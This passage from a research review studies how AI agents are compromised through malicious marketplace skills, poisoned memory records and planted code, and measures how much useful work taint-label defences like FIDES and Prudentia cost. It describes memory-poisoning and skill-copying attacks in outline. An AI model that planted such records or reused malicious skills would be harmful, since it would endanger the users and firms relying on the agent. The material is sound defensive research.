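The existing formats could carry the missing information. in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software, attaches a typed claim to a particular file. A firm could define a type of claim that lists every item in the agent's context when it wrote the script, with each item's label. The application would have to write this list, since the model's own account of its sources is unreliable.

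### Malicious skills in public collections

Most surveys cover skills that people publish, so they show what an agent might copy from but not how often agents write harmful skills themselves. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them with fixed rules and language models. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% and patterns that strongly suggested malice in 5.2%. Their broad definition of a vulnerability includes careless practices such as leaving a dependency's version open. The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times higher for skills with scripts than for those with instructions alone. On a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the problems this method flagged were real, and it found 82.5% of all the real problems.

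Pandey and colleagues scanned their 6,309 skills in July and August 2026 and judged 206 malicious and 132 suspicious, or 5.4% in total. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools. They read in full 140 of the skills judged harmless and found no missed threats, but they give no figure for false alarms. Metano Labs, where three of them work, built and runs the scanner. No third party evaluated it, and the researchers had no outside data for checking its verdicts.

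Another study they cite used stricter evidence and found a much lower rate. It picked 4,287 suspicious skills out of 98,380, ran them in isolation and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. That is a minimum, because the study ran only the skills that its first filter had selected. At the other extreme, *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 6% and 46.8% of skills, depending on the marketplace. These rates depend too much on the method for any of them to serve as the probability that a given skill is safe.

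A few publishers can also be responsible for many bad skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on the ClawHub marketplace in which investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Publishing required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

### Attacks through stored experience

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested how documentation could plant false experience in an agent's memory, using the data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT with GPT-4o. The agent read a document and ran code in it, which created a store of 110 records of supposedly successful work. Ten of them recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of these (47.9%) were unsafe, although unsafe records made up only 9% of the store.

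This experiment measured retrieval, not how often the agent then took the shortcuts, and the researchers wrote all the records and requests. They propose that the agent sign each record after completing and checking a task, and ignore unsigned ones. They didn't test this, and the signature-only version of *MemLineage* failed to stop a similar attack. Signing would keep out records that someone else wrote, but the Hostlane script would still be signed because the agent wrote it and it worked.

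Wu and colleagues tested whether agents copy harmful code into their own skills by planting malicious programs in a skill library and giving the agents 153 software tasks. Across six models, the agents wrote a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, up to 32 percentage points more than in a control without harmful code. The agents only had to retrieve the planted programs as examples, not run them. Defences that block known names or check the original submission missed the copies, because the agents had written them under new names. After the researchers removed the planted programs, three of the six models kept producing malicious skills from the copies.

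A fixed instruction not to imitate that style of code reduced the rate to at most 6.7%. Wu and colleagues describe this as a soft control that depends on the model, so they pair it with a quarantine for unsigned skills. If labels were inherited instead, and the planted programs were labeled U, every skill that an agent wrote after retrieving one would also be untrusted, whatever its name. Harmless skills written in the same sessions would get the label too.

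A skill can inherit a label only if there is a record of what it was derived from, and that record also helps with repairs. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) shows that whenever at least one descendant has inherited a skill's fault, deleting the skill and all its descendants is better than deleting the skill alone. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) recommends treating the creation of a skill from experience as an authorisation decision that takes the experience's origin into account.

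No tested system appears to carry a trust label from a documentation page into a skill an agent writes, and from there to the skill's actions. *MemLineage* follows labels between memory entries, and Zhou and colleagues' types follow values within a program. If the file store kept labels, FIDES would label the Hostlane script when the agent saved it, but the AgentDojo tests of FIDES included no stored skills. Until someone tests the whole path, a firm that lets its agents write skills from web pages has to treat each skill as untrusted code.

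## How much useful work do cautious labels cost?

A firm that treats every skill written from a web page as untrusted code has to review or restrict many harmless skills. Untrusted notes create a similar burden, which grows as agents write new notes from old ones.

### How over-tainting builds up

If an agent has an independent 10% chance of reading something untrusted at each step, its context has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of still being clean after 20 steps.

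Stored notes carry the taint into later sessions. Suppose that writing a note involves the same 10% chance of reading fresh untrusted text, and that each note also draws on three notes from the previous generation. If u_g is the untrusted share of generation g, then

u₁ = 0.1 and u_(g+1) = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − u_g)³

| Generation | Chances to pick up taint | Untrusted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
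| 2 | 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 13 | 75% |
| 4 | 40 | 99% |

A fourth-generation note depends on 40 occasions when the agent might have read untrusted text, and it is trusted only if the agent read none on any of them. An agent that rarely reads outside text might have a 1% chance of reading untrusted text on each occasion. Then 33% of its fourth-generation notes and 70% of its fifth-generation notes would be untrusted, so the lower rate delays the build-up of untrusted notes by about two generations.

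Real notes share ancestors, which slows the process, so these figures are only illustrative. They also count labels without measuring the harm those labels do. An untrusted label does little harm if the user only reads the notes. Useful work is lost when an action needs a trusted note and the available one is labeled untrusted.

### What the checks cost FIDES

Costa and colleagues measured how many of AgentDojo's harmless user tasks GPT-4o completed with and without policy checks. The last column shows the share of tasks they classified as data-independent, meaning that the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the tools return.

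| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, checks | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 95% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 90% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 57% |

When both had checks, FIDES's average completion rate across the four environments was 8 points higher than the basic planner's. The exception was travel, where the checks hardly affected the basic planner because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no data reaches an unauthorised reader. FIDES still hid the data in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the checked basic planner grew to 16%.

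With its checks on, FIDES's average task completion was about 34 points lower than that of an undefended basic planner. It was already 23.7 points behind with the checks off, so most of the loss did not come from blocked actions. The checks added only about another 10 points to the gap. With o1, the gap without checks shrank to 6.3%.

The policies in these tests allow most actions when the choice of tool is trusted, so FIDES should in principle complete every data-independent task. It came within about 4 points of that limit in banking and 10 in Slack. The policy is meant to block most of the remaining tasks there, such as reading a file and then making the payment it describes, because the checks can't distinguish a genuine file from a malicious one.

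In workspace and travel, FIDES fell 36 and 49 points short of the limit, which suggests that the model caused the shortfall rather than the policy. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and didn't consistently use the quarantined model, though it was able to. In one Slack task, it tainted its context by listing all the channels, although the user had already named the ones it needed.

The limit is approximate because a planner that couldn't read any untrusted data still completed some tasks that required it, by guessing an argument or by doing nothing when that happened to be correct.

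Attacks narrow the gap in completed tasks between defended and undefended agents, because injected instructions also distract undefended agents. Under attack, the undefended basic planner's completion rate in Slack fell from 93.3% to 67.6%. Its average lead over FIDES with checks across the four environments shrank from 34 points to 22.

### Newer models and stricter rules

Better models make fewer mistakes with variables, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4 on the 21 Slack tasks without attacks. The table shows their combined results.

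| System | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA | 64 of 84 (76%) | 37 of 84 (44%) |
| CaMeL | 61 of 84 (73%) | 20 of 84 (24%) |

With policies, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks per model, while FIDES with GPT-4o averaged 10. The systems and their policies differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but newer models don't seem to have removed the loss in Slack. ELBA does better than CaMeL because its agents can read data before deciding what to do next, so they make more model calls, and ELBA took about three times as long to run.

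*SPA* also requires trusted arguments, so its rules are stricter than those in the FIDES tests. With GPT-5.4 nano as the planner, it completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29% with them. About 81% of runs reached execution without the checks and 37% with them.

Treating tool descriptions as untrusted reduced task completion even more. In a mode where the planner invents the tools it needs and software then matches them to real ones, the system completed 14.1% of tasks even without label checks. About three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching step.

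Cautious rules can also save work when a trusted source has everything the task needs. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents running Sonnet 5 compiled bibliographies on 100 topics. ELBA, which could only copy entries from a trusted database, made no errors in 925 citations. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong and made about four times as many model calls. A purchasing agent might benefit similarly from taking account numbers from a complete supplier registry.

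### Counting questions as well as failures

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label-based defences because it compares a defended agent that can't ask for help with an undefended agent that acts without asking. Many real agents ask for approval before consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools by itself and asks the user before running others.

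They propose two measures. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that the system can't show to be allowed, so that a person has to decide. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) ÷ n

HITL load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate and HITL for human in the loop. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without asking anything. The researchers assume that the user approves every request in a successful run. Endorsements and approvals each count as one question.

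They ran AgentDojo five times with each planner and gave every planner the option of asking. The undefended planner had to ask before every consequential action, and the others only when a policy check failed. These are the averages for GPT-5:

| Planner | Completed with no questions | With at most one question | With unlimited questions | Questions over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
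| Basic, asks every time | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Whether labels increase or reduce the work an agent completes unsupervised therefore depends on what the firm would do without them. If it would have approved every payment by hand, FIDES increases the share of tasks that need no supervision from 35% to 57%. If it would have let the agent act freely, FIDES without questions has a completion rate about 15 points below the undefended planner's 72.3%. Prudentia, which plans around the policies, has no such shortfall and completed 72.7% of tasks without asking a question. Under Costa and colleagues' classification, about 79% of the benchmark's tasks are data-independent.

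These gains depend on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without asking questions than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and asked more questions on the tasks it completed (23.8 against 7.8). With o3-mini and o4-mini, it asked fewer questions than FIDES and completed more tasks without asking any.

Because the question counts leave out failed tasks, a planner that fails often can appear to need little help. In those tasks, the agents often repeated calls that the policy had already rejected, and a real user would see those requests too. FIDES' count with GPT-4o is low partly because it completed only 56.3% of the tasks, even with unlimited questions. For GPT-5, the basic planners' counts varied by about 14 questions between runs, so the difference between 52.0 and 40.4 may be due to chance.

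The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Prudentia needed no approvals in 84 cases with planted instructions, while the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per case, depending on the model and website. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every comparison, because the planted text often confused the basic agent. But WASP has only two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on what the page says.

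### Questions, model calls and labelling

If a purchasing agent handled 97 requests a day like those in AgentDojo, the GPT-5 results suggest it would ask the user about 52 questions when it asks every time, 41 with FIDES and 7 with Prudentia. Frequent questions can cause confirmation fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on this from security prompts and clinical alerts, but they didn't measure fatigue, and their simulated user doesn't get tired.

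The measures also treat all questions as equally hard. Approving a payment of a stated amount to account 4417 means checking two numbers. Endorsing a whole email also counts as one question, but it takes much more reading.

Hidden variables and explicit planning require more model calls. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task costs on average 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a basic planner with label checks, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the environment. Much of the increase comes from Prudentia's long instructions. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs, and the extra cents are probably worth less than the time a person needs to answer a question.

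Someone also has to label the tools and write the policies. For the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues wrapped AgentDojo's tools in code that labels the individual fields of each result. They used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although someone might have shared it more widely. For WASP, Kolluri and colleagues sorted 12 browser tools by hand, treating clicking and typing as consequential but scrolling and opening a tab as harmless. They labelled posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the rest of the page as trusted. A firm would have to make such decisions for every website its agent uses.

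A cautious label can also stop an agent from acting on a correct memory. A supplier may list its delivery days only on its website. The purchasing agent can store them and tell the user about them, but under a strict policy it can't schedule an order that depends on them without asking.

Some systems also hide such memories. In Karunanidhi's test with correct answers labelled untrusted, the stronger ranking penalty cut accuracy from 86% to 4%, and the agent said it didn't know in 96% of its answers. This is safer than a false answer, but the firm still loses the information. The same penalty seemed to work well in his other test, where the harmless untrusted entries never contained the answers, so hiding them only removed distractions.

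### What each remedy recovers

The table compares ways to recover useful work lost to cautious labels. The figures come from different tests and models, so they can't be ranked or added together.

| Remedy | What it recovers | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer labels | Actions that need only the trusted parts of a mixed context | In a scripted test for *MemLineage*, checking each argument allowed 9 of 13 legitimate actions, and blocking on any untrusted text allowed none | A wrongly labelled field lets false data through |
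| Hidden variables | Tasks whose steps don't depend on untrusted content | Average gain of 8 points with GPT-4o and 16% with o1 over a checked basic planner | A false value can still reach a tool |
| Typed outputs | Tasks that depend on a small fact from untrusted text | No loss for Jacob and colleagues' shopping and calendar agents, but a fall from 68% to 45% for bug fixing | A short answer can be wrong and still trigger an action |
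| Influence tests | Notes that the untrusted text didn't affect | Siddiqui and colleagues' search found 39% to 57% of the possible label improvements on news questions when the context held the relevant articles | The rewritten note may lack a fact, and an attacker can affect which label the system keeps |
| Corroboration | Values that independent trusted sources confirm | Raised Louck's completion rate from 77% to 96% | The sources may share an error or both be compromised |
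| User confirmation | Whatever the user is able to judge | With GPT-5, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks without questions and 78.9% with unlimited questions | A tired user approves something harmful |

Finer labels and hidden variables are good places to start because they keep taint from spreading without anyone having to raise a label. If hidden variables keep nine out of ten untrusted items out of the planner's context, the chance of picking up taint in the earlier arithmetic falls from 10% to 1%, and the untrusted share of the fourth generation falls from 99% to 33%. This reduction applies only to notes the planner writes, not to the quarantined model's summaries of hidden pages.

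An influence test can recover the Mill Lane address from a mixed note, but the firm still needs corroboration or the user's approval before it acts on the account number.

The timing of an endorsement also affects how many questions the user gets. Suppose the user verifies account 4417 as soon as the agent saves the note. Later summaries and payment plans that draw on the note can then be trusted, if their other sources are too. If the user waits, each payment that relies on one of those texts may raise its own question. But if the user verifies the account by mistake, the error spreads to all of those texts, and the firm would have to find them.

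*SPA* also proposes setting a separate trust requirement for each argument, so a payment tool could require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted reference number. This and limited endorsement after an explicit check are both untested suggestions for future work.

### Short tests and long-lived agents

Most of these figures come from AgentDojo, where the agent never starts with old notes, so taint can't build up over generations. The tasks are also short. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, a basic planner with label checks took about two to seven turns per task on average. If each turn had a 10% chance of adding taint, a context would stay clean for five turns 59% of the time, but for 50 turns only 0.5%.

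Costa and colleagues based their labels on where the benchmark's attacks appear, which may also make the tests easier than real use. A firm without that information would have to label more data as untrusted and would probably see more blocked actions.

The limited direct evidence about memory doesn't show the loss of useful work increasing. In *SPA*, label checks cut completed tasks by about 45% on the ordinary benchmark and by about 44% in the test with conversations of two to five turns. Without label checks, hiding stored values from the planner lowered completion by only 3.4 points overall, but from 81.3% to 56.2% in banking.

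Those conversations are too short to test the build-up. The system clears its memory after each one, and a plan usually retrieves one earlier result rather than a summary of many. A purchasing agent might work for a year, rewriting its supplier notes every month and using them for hundreds of orders.

Memory can also reduce the amount of useful work lost, since a supplier's address that has been carefully endorsed once can be used for every later order, and facts that the user dictates start out trusted. Whether memory helps overall depends on how often the agent reads outside text and how much it mixes notes. The loss would probably still grow for an agent that repeatedly summarises everything it knows.

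A better test would run the same agent through several hundred tasks without clearing its store. For each month, it could report TCR@0, the number of questions per task, and the untrusted share of the notes. Comparing mixed summaries with summaries that keep trusted and untrusted notes apart would also show how much of the loss of useful work comes from mixing them.
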